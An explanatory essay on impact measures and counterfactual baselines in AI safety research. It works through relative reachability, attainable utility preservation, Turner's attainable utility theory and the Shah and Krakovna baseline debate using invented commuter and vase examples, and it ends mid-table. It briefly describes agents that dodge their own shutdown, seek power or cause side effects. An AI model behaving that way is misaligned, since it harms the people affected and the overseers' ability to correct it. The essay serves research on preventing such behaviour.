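# Are counterfactual baselines for AI impact well-defined, and must they be to capture what feels impactful to people?

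## What is an impact measure, and what is its baseline?

An impact measure is a score of how much an artificial agent changes things. AI safety researchers proposed such scores as a safeguard: the designer subtracts the score from the agent's task reward, so that a large disturbance reduces the agent's total reward even if nobody thought to forbid it. The baseline is what the score compares the actual outcome with. If a robot tidies a flat from nine to ten o'clock, its measured impact depends on whether the baseline is the flat as it was at nine or as it would have been at ten had the robot done nothing.

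### What an objective leaves out

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot rewarded for moving a box across a room. A vase stands in the way. The reward covers only the box, so the robot will probably knock the vase over if the direct route is even slightly quicker. The designer can add a penalty for breaking vases, but the robot could also damage the walls or short out sockets, and nobody can list every such harm in advance. An objective that covers only one part of a large environment implies indifference to the rest. Amodei and colleagues also expect the changes the objective leaves out to be bad on average, because the current state of the world may already reflect people's preferences, and a random change would then be more likely to make things worse than better.

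Researchers call a change of this kind a side effect. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind, defined it as an impact on the environment that the agent does not need for its objective. Breaking the vase counts because the robot could have gone round it.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, a paper that later work usually dates to 2017, had a far more capable system in mind. Shutting down the internet is one way to filter spam. A designer can write safety clauses into the goal, but the list has to grow as the system's power grows. They proposed a single general penalty instead:

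$$U = u - \mu R$$

Here $u$ measures how well the AI does its task, $R$ measures its impact, and $\mu$ sets how much impact matters relative to the task. The task score $u$ is capped but $R$ is not, so no amount of success at filtering spam can outweigh the impact of remaking the world.

### The formula and its parts

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, restated the idea for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. A state is a description of the environment at one moment. An action is what the agent does at one step, and a policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. A value function gives, for every state, the total reward that the agent can expect from there onward, usually with later rewards counting for less. The no-op is the action that the designer designates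 as doing nothing; Krakovna and colleagues assume that it has the same effect as switching the agent off for that step. At step $t$ the agent receives

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r(s_t, a_t)$ is the task reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, $s_{t+1}$ is the resulting state, and $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state. The deviation measure $d$ turns the difference between the last two states into a number, and $\beta$ is the weight on that number.

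The formula penalizes wanted changes as well as unwanted ones, since both are deviations. The balance between $r$ and $\beta$ determines which changes are worth making. An agent will break eggs to make an omelette because the large reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for the eggs. It won't break a vase to arrive a few seconds sooner, because the reward for that is too small.

The choice of $d$ matters a good deal. Amodei and colleagues warned that a plain distance between states depends on how the designer describes the states: a spinning fan is a constant environment under one description and a constantly changing one under another. Armstrong and Levinstein suggested tracking millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and taking as $R$ the largest difference that turning the AI on makes to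 the probability of any combination of their values. Krakovna and colleagues compare options. To compute their relative reachability measure, one takes each of the $N$ possible states $z$, works out how much less reachable it is from the current state $c$ than from the baseline state $b$, counts any gain as zero, and averages the results:

$$d(c; b) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{z} \max\big(0,\, \rho(b; z) - \rho(c; z)\big)$$

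In its simplest form, $\rho(x; y)$ is 1 if the agent can get from $x$ to $y$ and 0 if it cannot. Suppose only two vases in a room can change, and each is either whole or broken, so the room has four possible states. From the state with both vases whole, the agent can reach all four. Breaking one vase makes two states unreachable, so the penalty is 0.5. Breaking both makes three unreachable, so the penalty is 0.75. A cruder measure, which depends only on whether the agent can still return to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty of 1 in either case, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to avoid breaking the other.

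Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, widened the comparison from states that the agent could reach to goals that it could achieve. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals $R_1, R_2, \dots$ and penalises

$$\sum_i \big| Q_{R_i}(s, a) - Q_{R_i}(s, \varnothing) \big|$$

where $Q_{R_i}(s, a)$ is how well the agent can expect to achieve goal $i$ if it takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varnothing$ is the no-op. The bars mean that gains in ability cost as much as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this because an agent that dodges its own shutdown keeps more ability than one that submits to it, and a penalty on losses alone would miss that. The auxiliary goals need not resemble what the designer wants. In experiments on small grid-shaped worlds, as few as five randomly generated goals were enough to get useful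 caution.

### Five baselines

Both measures need a baseline state. The starting-state baseline is the state of the world when the agent began. It requires no guess about what might have happened otherwise, but it counts changes the agent didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands, as the agent's impact. An agent penalized for impact measured this way therefore has a reason to stop other things from changing.

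The initial inaction baseline is the state that would have come about had the agent done nothing since it began. Armstrong and Levinstein use a version in which nobody ever succeeds in turning the AI on. They suppose that the signal that starts the AI runs along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. "The AI stayed off" is then an event with a probability, and one can ask what the world would probably look like given that event. Krakovna and colleagues instead use a policy of taking the no-op action at every step. The two versions can give different baseline states, since a robot standing motionless in a corridor is an obstacle, whereas one that never started up may still be in its box.

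Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of taking its latest action. Each comparison starts from the state left by the agent's earlier actions. Looking only one step ahead misses delayed effects. For example, a vase that the agent has just dropped from a tall building is still whole. Designers therefore add inaction rollouts, which predict what follows if the agent does nothing from a given state onward. They then compare a rollout from the actual state with one from the baseline state.

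Krakovna, posting as Vika (2020), in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, lists these three as the baselines in common use. In the comments she explains that a baseline describes what happens by default, not what ought to happen. If nobody deploys the agent and someone dies, that death isn't part of the agent's impact. Turner and colleagues read each choice of baseline as an assumption about why the world suits people as well as it does. The assumption may be that its initial arrangement suits them, that the processes already under way do, or that other agents, including people, keep readjusting it in response to what the agent does.

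The remaining two baselines are defined from the standpoint of a person affected by an event. The previous-state baseline is that person's prospects just before the event. The expected-behaviour baseline is what would have happened if the agent had acted as that person expected. Both came up in a 2020 comment thread where Krakovna and the alignment researcher Rohin Shah discussed which baseline is the natural one.

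### A parcel, a gust of wind and a vase

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that opens the front door to go to the store and lets in wind that breaks a vase. A delivery robot in a similar house shows how all five baselines differ.

The robot is in the hall with a parcel for the neighbour. The front door is shut, and a vase stands on the hall table. The robot opens the door, leaves it open, and sets the parcel down on the neighbour's step. Meanwhile, a gust of wind knocks over the vase and breaks it. In the first version of this story, the wind came through a window that the resident had left open, and it would have knocked over the vase whatever the robot did with the door. In the second, the window was shut and the wind came in through the door.

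| Baseline | Comparison | Wind through the window | Wind through the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The hall before the robot moved | The vase counts against the robot | The vase counts against the robot |
| Initial inaction | The robot stands still throughout | It does not count: the vase breaks anyway | It counts: the door stays shut and the vase survives |
| Stepwise inaction, with rollouts | The robot does nothing in place of its latest action | It does not count | It counts once, when the robot opens the door |
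| Previous state | The resident's prospects just before the gust | The resident has suffered a loss, whoever or whatever caused it | The same |
| Expected behaviour | The robot does what the resident expected | It does not count, unless the resident expected the robot to shut the window | It counts if the resident expected the robot to shut the door |

In the stepwise row, the vase counts only because of the rollouts. The vase is still standing just after the robot opens the door, and by the time it falls, the open door is part of the baseline. Even with rollouts, walking away from the open door adds no penalty, since doing nothing at that moment would also have left it open. Krakovna and colleagues recommend the initial inaction baseline for this reason.

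The choice of baseline can greatly change the robot's score for the same actions. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the delivery earns 10 points, $\beta$ is 1, $d$ is 1 for a parcel out of place and 4 for a broken vase, and only the final moment is scored. With the wind coming through the window, the robot gets 10 − 5 = 5 under the starting-state baseline and 10 − 1 = 9 under initial inaction. It loses a point for the parcel under both baselines, because moving the parcel is a change like any other.

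### Two jobs for one word

The previous-state row of the table does not show who was responsible for what happened to the vase, so it is useless for penalising a robot. It is still a fair record of what happened to the resident. "Impact" here means both a quantity for a designer to penalise and what people find important.

The jobs are easy to confuse because a penalty is supposed to track things that matter. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that every action or inaction physically changes the whole future, so they want to prevent important impacts. But their treatment of importance differs from ordinary usage. They imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on election day. He gets apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob partly as a result, and Alice wins. They hold that this should count as low impact, because many trivial things could have swung such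 a close election and nobody could have predicted that this one would. That is sensible for a penalty, but Bob would still consider the result important.

A welcome surprise also shows that the two jobs differ. It may matter enormously to the person who gets it, yet Amodei and colleagues see no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. But the two jobs are not wholly independent. Krakovna told AXRP that an impact measure probably cannot be useful without some information about human preferences. Alex Turner, commenting on Vika's post, separated two tasks for the penalty, stopping catastrophic power-seeking and preventing unwanted side effects such as running over cats. He thought that a clean solution to power-seeking, if there is one, would not have to distinguish a cat from a pigeon. If he is right, a penalty could stop catastrophic power-seeking without matching anyone's sense of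 what is impactful.

### What "well-defined" asks of a baseline

A baseline is well-defined if it fixes one comparison outcome, or one probability distribution over outcomes, without leaving any further choice to whoever applies it. The starting state comes closest because it is a matter of record. An inaction baseline is a counterfactual claim about what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. In a toy environment, the no-op usually settles what "nothing" means, but Krakovna said in the same AXRP interview that doing nothing is not so well defined in the real world. In an example from Amodei and colleagues, a robot carrying a heavy box does something quite drastic if it suddenly stops halfway.

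Recent work still relies on such comparisons, and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) describes impact measures in general as penalties for deviating from a baseline. When a formal model needs a default, its designers stipulate one. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) add to their model separate probabilities for how the world develops if nobody deploys the agent, and treat any result worse than the expected value without deployment as detrimental. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which covers pricing agents' actions for insurance, allows a contract to identify the no-op. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that researchers have mostly studied unrequested changes by language-model agents at evaluation time. *HarvestBench*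 (2026), for instance, tests whether such agents will spend fuel to avoid killing animals, a harm that its designers chose in advance.

Stipulating a baseline makes it possible to calculate a penalty, but it does not show that the situation itself determines that baseline. So for each baseline, we can ask whether it is well-defined and how much its user has to specify. We can also ask whether a baseline must be well-defined to describe what people find important. People's sense of what matters may itself be vague, in which case a vague baseline could describe it accurately. Or the baseline could be so vague that it fits any reaction after the fact and explains none of them.

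## What makes an event feel like a big deal to someone?

In *Reframing Impact*, an illustrated series of posts that he began in 2019, Alex Turner proposed that people feel an impact when their beliefs change about how well they can get what they want. He called this attainable utility theory. Attainable utility is how well someone can expect to achieve a given goal from their current position.

### Expecting the sun to explode

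Turner (2019), in *Deducing Impact*, asks readers to imagine that the sun goes supernova. This would be a disaster for anyone on Earth, almost regardless of their goals, but an alien on a distant planet would just see a bright star and carry on as before.

Turner then imagines that everyone had grown up believing the sun was going to explode. Learning that it won't would be enormous news to them, but the same fact has no impact on real people, because they already expect it. Turner concludes that impact is comparative. By the same reasoning, the explosion would have no impact, in his sense, on people who had expected it all their lives, even though it would kill them.

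In the same series, Turner imagines the Pebblehoarders, robots who value only collections of pebbles. If every pebble on their planet turned to obsidian, they would lose everything they care about, but humans would be unaffected. An asteroid hitting Earth would matter to both humans and Pebblehoarders if they were there. Turner calls the part of an impact that depends on having particular goals "value impact", and the part that would matter to almost anyone in the same position "objective impact". A promotion has both, because the new job matters to someone who wanted it and the extra money is useful for nearly anything.

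Turner contrasts this theory with the idea that impact depends mainly on how much the world changes. Rearranging stars that nobody can ever reach would be a vast physical change, but nobody would care. He also asks readers to imagine receiving a $20,000 bonus without knowing what anything is made of, and predicts that it would feel just as big as it does to someone who knows about atoms. He argues that if people judged impact from a detailed description of the world, changing the description should change the feeling.

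The evidence for all this is introspection. In the comments on his next post, *Attainable Utility Theory*, Turner said that the 20 or so people he had shown the first part of the series shared the intuitions, though he acknowledged that other minds might differ. By the end of the series he was 95% confident that the theory describes how people feel impacted. That is high confidence for a claim based on thought experiments and the reactions of friends. Neither he nor his commenters ran anything like the experiments psychologists have done on surprise and emotion.

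### Felt impact as a prediction error

Turner gave the theory a more exact form by matching felt impact with a quantity from reinforcement learning, the temporal-difference error. An agent that is learning a value function has to revise its estimates as experience comes in. It can wait until the end of a run and add up all the reward it received, or it can revise after a single step. *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning* (2019) gives the target for the one-step method as the reward now plus the discounted value of the next state. The temporal-difference error is the gap between that target and the old estimate:

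$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

$V(s)$ is the value the agent assigned to the old state, $V(s')$ is the value it assigns to the new one, and $r$ is the reward it received in moving between them. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. A positive error means things are going better than the agent predicted.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (Rojas and Lee, 2026) traces the idea to a 1988 paper by Richard Sutton. Sutton first described the error as the difference between successive predictions, and later in the same paper as the difference between a target, like the one above, and a prediction. Researchers have used the two descriptions interchangeably, but Rojas and Lee show that they are not always equivalent. The formula above uses the second description.

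One of Turner's examples is a traffic jam, which is a big deal to commuters who are running late and to hardly anyone else. Suppose a commuter is on the slip road to a motorway. She loses 5 points in fuel and bother by getting onto the motorway. The rest of the trip is then worth 100 points if the road is clear, because she gets to work on time, and 40 if it is jammed. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9.

If she is sure that the road is clear, her prospects on the slip road are worth −5 + 0.9 × 100 = 85. She comes round the bend and sees a jam. The error is

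$$\delta = -5 + 0.9 \times 40 - 85 = -54$$

and she feels awful. Now suppose she heard about the jam on the radio at breakfast and had to drive in anyway. Her prospects on the slip road are then worth −5 + 0.9 × 40 = 31, and when she sees the jam the error is

$$\delta = -5 + 0.9 \times 40 - 31 = 0$$

She is just as late as before, but she learns nothing new from seeing the jam. If the road turned out to be clear after all, the error would be −5 + 90 − 31 = +54. This is a smaller version of the cancelled supernova example.

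The commuter with the radio felt the bad news at breakfast, when her estimate of the day fell, although no car had moved. So for the formula to describe feelings, $V$ has to depend on what the person knows, and a new belief alone can count as a "new state". Turner's wording allows for this, because he said that people feel impacted as new observations change their estimate of value.

He also specified which estimate he meant. It is on-policy, which means that it depends on what the person actually expects to do, and not on the best that they could do. In an example that a reader took up from the series, a sad person has three ways to spend the evening:

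| Option | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Mope and watch Netflix | 0.90 | 1 |
| Text an ex | 0.06 | −500 |
| Work | 0.04 | 10 |

The expected value of the evening is 0.9 − 30 + 0.4 = −28.7. If his phone dies and he chooses between the other two options in the same proportions as before, it rises to about 1.4, so the dead phone is very lucky for him. If we valued the evening by its best option, the dead phone would make no difference, because the best option is to work, which is worth 10 with or without a phone. Q-learning, another method in *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning*, values the next state by its best action. Turner's theory doesn't, so it requires people to have beliefs about their own future behaviour. He said nobody knows how to formalise that kind of reasoning, and he left it as a black box.

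How to measure the size of the feeling is a further choice. One reader of the series suggested dividing the change in expectation by the original expectation, so that impact would be a percentage. Another objected that this would overstate small final losses. If someone's prospects fall from 100 to 1 and then from 1 to 0, the first fall is 99% and the second is 100%, yet the first is surely worse. The temporal-difference error avoids this problem because it measures the change in the same units as the prospects.

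### What perfect foresight does to impact

In 2020, Rohin Shah withdrew a claim he had made on a podcast, that a person's power, in Turner's sense, would never change if that person had extremely good beliefs. Power in this sense is the average of what someone could attain across a wide variety of goals, and even a person with perfect beliefs can lose some of it by taking an irreversible step. Shah said the problem was instead with impact, because impact depends on the person's actual goal.

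He read Turner's idea of impact as the change in expected value from one state to the next, $V(s') - V(s)$. Take someone who knows exactly what will happen and what they will do, and leave out discounting. The value of the old state is then just the reward they are about to receive plus the value of the state they are about to reach:

$$V(s) = r + V(s')$$

Rearranging gives

$$V(s') - V(s) = -r$$

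The change in value is minus the reward just received, because that reward is no longer part of the future. (Shah's comment omits the minus sign, but this doesn't affect his argument.) In the commuter's case, with $\gamma$ set to 1, the slip road is worth −5 + 40 = 35 if she expects the jam, and the jammed motorway is worth 40. Her prospects improve by 5 when she joins a jam she knew about, because the reward of −5 for getting there is now in the past.

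Shah added that one could instead count reward over all time, past and future. The reward just received then stays in the total, so the change is $r + V(s') - V(s)$, which is the temporal-difference error with no discounting. For a person with perfect foresight, this is always zero. On either version, then, nothing that happens to such a person is news to them. Shah likewise concluded that if humans knew exactly what would happen at all times, nothing could ever be impactful to them.

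He was discussing an optimal agent, but the derivation also holds for agents that aren't optimal. A person with terrible habits who predicts them perfectly also gets a result of zero.

It does need the future to be certain. Another comment in the thread pointed out that even an omniscient agent may have to deal with chance in how the world develops. Suppose the commuter knows that the road jams on one morning in ten, at random, and nobody can tell in advance which morning it will be. Her beliefs are as good as they can be. With $\gamma$ back at 0.9, her prospects on the slip road are worth

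$$-5 + 0.9 \times (0.9 \times 100 + 0.1 \times 40) = 79.6$$

On a jammed morning the error is −5 + 36 − 79.6 = −48.6, and on a clear one it is −5 + 90 − 79.6 = +5.4. The average over ten mornings is zero. Her accurate beliefs about the commute remove any systematic error from her predictions, but the one jammed morning in ten is still a nasty shock.

Shah's result makes some sense as a description of feelings, since we would not expect someone who had foreseen everything to be startled. But a toothache still hurts even if you foresaw it, so under this theory the pain must count as negative reward, felt when it comes, and "impact" must refer only to news about the future. Shah thought the description held only roughly, because people are messy and uncertainty about how good the future will be also tends to feel impactful.

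The result is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to penalise impact, because penalising a quantity that is always zero has no effect. Shah said this made him slightly more pessimistic about other impact measures too, though he granted that relative reachability and attainable utility preservation avoid the problem because they do not use the person's actual goal.

Victoria Krakovna replied that he had built the problem in. "Change in my ability to get what I want" is a broad idea, she wrote, and it leaves open what to measure the change from and how to take the difference. Shah had chosen the previous state as the baseline and had let gains and losses keep their signs. She called this a nonstandard choice, and offered another:

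$$\text{Impact}(s, a) = \big|\, E[V(s, a)] - E[V(s, \text{noop})] \,\big|$$

Here $E$ is an expected value, and $V(s, a)$ is how well the person can do if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. This measure applies the stepwise inaction baseline to the person's own goal. Krakovna regarded the existing penalties as approximations to this measure, because a designer who doesn't know the person's goal uses a set of goals in the hope of covering it.

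Suppose a traffic-control system causes the commuter's jam by closing a lane every Monday, and she knows the timetable by heart. Her prospects on the slip road are worth 31 with the lane closed and would be worth 85 if the system did nothing. Every Monday, Krakovna's formula gives an impact of 54, while the temporal-difference error is zero because she expects the closure. The results differ because of the change of baseline. Taking the absolute value alone would not have helped, because with the previous state as baseline it only turns $-r$ into the size of $r$.

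Turner partly agreed with both of them. He accepted Shah's reading that, under the theory, people feel impacted when new observations change their on-policy estimate of value, and that this change is the temporal-difference error. But he said the theory only describes when and how people feel impacted, and that the rest of the series addresses how to build agents that don't impact us much. Shah later added a note to his comment saying that Krakovna had persuaded him to put less weight on intuitions from the series, because it takes the point of view of someone to whom things happen, whereas an impact measure is usually meant for an AI system whose actions affect others.

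This settles the formal puzzle, but the description is still narrower than the way people ordinarily talk about impact. The Monday commuter feels no jolt when she reaches the jam. But if asked whether the lane closure has a big impact on her life, she may well say yes, comparing her Mondays with Mondays on which the lane stays open. Turner's theory explains why she feels no jolt, while her complaint uses something closer to Krakovna's baseline, and both could be right about what people find impactful. Krakovna and Shah later argued about which comparison is the natural one, with examples from a crowded bus and a busy road.

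### The taxi driver and the dead planet

Some readers thought Turner's theory was wrong even about what feels impactful. A commenter called Slider, writing under *Attainable Utility Theory*, described a taxi driver whose customer announces a destination. The address determines everything the driver does for the next half hour, but no address is better or worse than another. Slider called this very impactful. Turner replied that learning the address does not change how well the driver can get what he wants, and that imagining the situation "just feels like learning something."

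Slider was not satisfied, and said that the word "impact" was for changes of this kind. He would have accepted a theory about *how* we can get what we want, rather than *how well*. How well we can get it is a single quantity that can only go up or down, but a person whose life has changed may think "this is my life now" without finding it better or worse.

Another commenter imagined a planet of aliens, some happy and some in great pain, in proportions that make an observer exactly indifferent to whether the planet exists. The observer learns that something vaporised it long ago. Nobody could have prevented it, and the news doesn't change the observer's plans. The commenter thought it would still feel like a big deal. On this view, the feeling is a proxy for effects on our values and our ability to achieve them, and a contrived enough case can trigger it without any such effect. Turner said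 the news would not feel at all impactful to him.

The same commenter wondered whether the feeling might track the value of information instead, meaning how much a piece of news helps someone to decide what to do. Turner, for his part, thought that Slider might have in mind surprisal, which measures how improbable the news was. The cases separate these ideas fairly well:

| News | Change in prospects | Value of the information | Improbability | Reported feeling |
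|---|---|---|---|---|
| The expected supernova is off | Large | Large: people can plan again | Large | Turner: a big deal. Slider: more like "what now?" |
| The taxi customer gives an address | None | Large: the driver needs it to choose a route | Large: there are many addresses | Slider: impactful. Turner: not |
| The alien planet is gone | None | None | Large | The commenter: impactful. Turner: not |

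The value of information fits Slider's taxi driver example but not the alien planet example it was proposed to explain. Improbability fits both commenters' reports, but it also includes many events that don't feel like a big deal. For example, the winning lottery numbers are among the least likely things anyone learns in a week, but they don't matter to someone without a ticket.

A better explanation of the alien planet may be that the losses and gains are each enormous but sum to zero. Turner's theory adds everything up before comparing totals, so equal losses and gains cancel. They wouldn't cancel under his own penalty, which scores each auxiliary goal separately. People may do something similar when they hear about the planet, though three people's reports of what they imagined can't establish that. If they do, the felt impact of an event is several temporal-difference errors rather than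 one, and Slider was right to object to a single quantity.

Turner defended the theory against these cases by telling the person who came up with the alien planet case that he was using examples to point at a particular feeling, and that anyone who looked for edge cases with a different feeling in mind would probably find some. This may be true, but if only reports of the right feeling count, and the right feeling is the one that follows changes in attainable utility, then no report can count against the theory.

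A reader raised a version of this worry, saying that it was hard to understand the claim without making it a tautology. Turner replied, "Well, the claim is tautological, after all!" He said he had not meant to surprise anyone. In his view, the claim seems obvious once stated, but almost all earlier writing on impact had failed to acknowledge that we want an AI to leave us able to get what we want. Researchers had instead looked at vases and at disruption of the environment.

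How far he had to concede this depends on what "want" means. When another reader asked, he said he hadn't thought about it much, and tentatively used a distinction from neuroscience between wanting, which drives action, and liking. Losing the ability to like anything seemed terrible to him but not the worst possible loss, since he also cares about the world, while losing the ability to want seemed more like losing control of his own life. He guessed that how good things are for someone depends on some mixture of what they like and what they endorse, and that wanting matters when they predict what they will do.

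If "what I want" just means "whatever makes things feel like a big deal to me", the theory is empty. The alien planet becomes a real test if we instead infer what people want from their choices, before asking how any news felt, because an observer who would make no effort to save or destroy the planet might still be shaken to hear that it was gone. The comparison with earlier expectations has content however we define "want". It implies that two commuters with the same goals, stuck in the same jam and equally late, will feel differently on seeing it if only one of them heard about it on the radio at breakfast.

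## How did the disagreement over a natural baseline run?

Krakovna's reply about perfect foresight did not settle whether the previous state was a natural baseline. She had called it nonstandard, but Shah thought it was the natural choice. They argued about this on the discussion forum LessWrong, in the comments on an April 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast episode, *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019*. In the episode, Shah imagined telling a powerful AI to pursue one thing without changing people's ability to pursue others. His fellow guest Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wondered how impact measures could ever work in such a system.

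In the comments, Shah began by claiming that humans find new information impactful when it changes how good they expect their future to be. If so, measuring impact means comparing the new expectation with the old one, which makes the previous state the natural baseline. Neither he nor Krakovna defined "natural". Shah seems to have meant that the baseline follows from what impact is, so nobody has to choose it.

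### The crowded bus

Krakovna agreed that the previous state is a natural baseline for the total impact on a person from all sources. But she thought the way to find how much of that impact one agent caused was to compare what happened with what would have happened if that agent had done nothing. At this point she had the stepwise inaction baseline in mind.

Krakovna's example was an unpleasant ride on a crowded bus. Person X steps on a passenger's foot and person Y steals his wallet. The total impact on the passenger, compared with his prospects before he got on, includes both. To find X's impact, she supposes that X does nothing and Y still steals the wallet. She finds Y's impact the same way.

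Suppose we score the harm to the passenger as 2 points for the sore foot and 50 for the lost wallet. The total impact is then 52, of which X caused 2 and Y caused 50. If we penalised X for the total, he would lose 52 points for stepping on the passenger's foot and would still lose 50 if he avoided it. This is why Krakovna said that total impact makes no sense as a penalty.

The two impacts add up to the passenger's total loss because the harms are independent. Suppose instead that Y could only take the wallet because the passenger had looked down at his foot. If X had done nothing, the passenger would also have kept his wallet, so X's impact is 52, while Y's is still 50. Their impacts now add up to 102, although the passenger lost only 52. Krakovna's instruction to assume that Y still steals the wallet no longer fits, because Y couldn't have stolen it without X. So even in this simple example,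 "the impact caused by this agent" depends on what we assume everyone else does in the comparison.

Shah objected to using inaction as the comparison, not to separating one agent's impact from the total. He wrote that, to the extent that there is a natural choice, it is "what the human expected the agent to do", and that the same reasoning had led him to the previous state. But the previous-state baseline uses what the passenger expected of the whole ride, while the expected-behaviour baseline changes only what one agent does, so that X behaves as the passenger expected and Y still steals the wallet.

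Shah's baseline and Krakovna's give the same answer in the bus example. Shah said this was because we don't usually expect a specific person to step on our feet or steal our wallet. Also, a passenger who does nothing and one who behaves normally both mostly just stand there. To tell the two baselines apart, Shah needed a case where normal behaviour takes constant effort.

### Every other driver goes comatose

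Shah used driving as his example. If every other driver on the road did nothing, they would all be comatose at the wheel, causing many accidents and an enormous traffic jam. Compared with that, other drivers constantly have a huge impact on you just by continuing to drive. Shah thought people plainly don't see it this way. They expect other drivers to drive normally, so normal driving has roughly zero impact, but a driver who fell comatose and caused an accident would have a large one.

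The baselines can give very different results. Suppose a commuter expects her drive to take 30 minutes, and it does. If all the other drivers went comatose, it would take 180 minutes, because she would have to wait while crews cleared the wrecks (both times are invented). Under the stepwise inaction baseline, the other drivers have saved her 150 minutes, but under Shah's baseline they have had no impact, because they did what she expected.

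The figure of 150 minutes is partly right, since the commuter does depend on thousands of strangers staying awake. But it isn't a good prediction of what she would say if someone at work asked whether anything had affected her on the way in.

On another day, one driver falls asleep and causes a crash, and the commuter's trip takes 75 minutes. Under Shah's baseline, the sleeping driver delayed her by 45 minutes, because she expected him to stay awake and the trip would then have taken 30. Under stepwise inaction, his impact is zero. That baseline is what would have happened if he had done nothing at that moment, and he did do nothing, so the actual trip and the comparison trip both take 75 minutes.

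The result for the other drivers as a group is also strange. If they had all gone comatose, her trip would have taken 180 minutes. It took 75 on the day one of them crashed, so they saved her 105 minutes, compared with 150 on the normal day. Ignoring the sign, their impact was smaller on the day of the crash.

Adding inaction rollouts makes the crash count, but at the wrong time. When the driver pulled out of his parking space that morning, a rollout would have predicted a crash, because a moving car with nobody steering it will hit something and a parked one won't. The measure therefore counts a crash for every driver who sets off, including those who stay awake, and adds nothing when this driver falls asleep.

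Krakovna, posting as Vika, describes the same pattern using a car that an AI is driving along a straight road. Once the car has accelerated, it keeps moving at a constant speed by default, so doing nothing will take it through a red light and into a pedestrian. With rollouts, the AI incurs a penalty for the predicted collision when it accelerates, whether or not it later stops. By the time it nears the light, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, so the AI has no reason to brake and would probably incur a further penalty for doing so.

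A reader of that post, adamShimi, wondered whether an impact measure could take into account the related intuition that doing nothing feels different when it means killing someone. Krakovna suspected that the intuition came partly from the wording, because "killing" already implies responsibility, and asked whether his question would remain if he avoided the word. I doubt that changing the words would remove the problem for the sleeping driver. Even if we say only that he sat still, his car drifted across the road, and the traffic stopped behind it, the delay still seems to be his doing, because he had put the car on the road.

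### The car that never left the garage

Krakovna accepted that stepwise inaction has problems and is probably not the final answer for penalties. She said she should have described inaction in general as the natural choice, rather than its stepwise form. A driver can also do nothing by never leaving the garage, which corresponds to the initial inaction baseline, where the AI is never deployed.

The change fixes the crash example. If the sleepy driver had stayed at home, the commuter would have arrived in 30 minutes, so he delayed her by 45 minutes. Krakovna's baseline now gives the same result as Shah's.

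One of Shah's two objections was that the roads are always empty under this baseline, so you would always feel an impact from not being able to drive at 120 mph. Suppose the commuter's trip would take 15 minutes on empty roads. Other drivers then add 15 minutes to her trip every normal day, although nothing has happened that she would think of mentioning.

But the roads are empty only if we keep all the other drivers at home together. Krakovna had written of "the other driver", and on the bus she had changed one person's behaviour at a time. Suppose there are 900 other drivers and each adds equally to the commuter's 15-minute delay. Keeping one of them at home would then save her a single second. Suppose also that any one of them could cause the 75-minute trip by falling asleep. The results, in minutes unless marked otherwise, are:

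| Baseline | All the others, normal day | All the others, crash day | One driver, normal day | The same driver, asleep on the crash day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise inaction | 150 saved | 105 saved | 45 saved | 0 |
| Initial inaction (the garage) | 15 lost | 60 lost | 1 second lost | 45 lost |
| Expected behaviour | 0 | 45 lost | 0 | 45 lost |

For a single driver, the garage baseline and Shah's baseline give almost the same answers on both days. Shah's objection about empty roads therefore counts against the garage baseline only if we treat the other drivers as one agent. That may be right if a single company's software drives all 900 cars. Someone has to decide whether the agent is the car or the fleet, because the commuter's loss on a normal day is one second if it is the car and 15 minutes if it is the fleet.

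Stepwise inaction does badly either way. It credits each of the 900 drivers with saving the commuter 45 minutes by staying awake, for a total of 675 hours saved on a half-hour drive.

A single driver who routinely behaves badly is a better test of Shah's baseline against the garage baseline. Suppose a van driver double-parks on the commuter's route every morning, which accounts for 10 minutes of her usual 30-minute commute. Under the garage baseline he delays her by 10 minutes a day, but under Shah's he has no impact because she expects him to be there. If he stays at home one morning and she arrives in 20 minutes, he has no impact under the garage baseline, but under Shah's he has saved her 10 minutes. Shah's baseline fits her pleasant surprise at finding the road clear, while the garage baseline fits what she would probably tell the council if she complained about the van.

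This also weakens Shah's remark about driving at 120 mph. He thought it wrong to say that ordinary traffic is always having an impact on you, and that seems right as a description of what a driver notices from minute to minute. But people also complain that traffic takes up too much of their lives, and they may well be comparing their commute with an emptier road when they do.

### When does doing nothing begin?

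Shah's other objection was about when the baseline should start. In reinforcement learning, an agent usually learns over many separate runs of a task, called episodes, and the start of an episode is an obvious point from which to imagine the agent doing nothing. Shah did not see how to apply this to humans, whose lives aren't divided into episodes.

The choice of starting point can change the answer. Suppose the driver who fell asleep is also a traffic engineer who retimed the lights on the commuter's route ten years ago, cutting her trip from 40 minutes to 30. On the day of the crash, her trip takes 75 minutes.

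| He does nothing from | Her trip would have taken | His impact on the crash day |
|---|---|---|
| The moment he nods off | 75 minutes | 0 |
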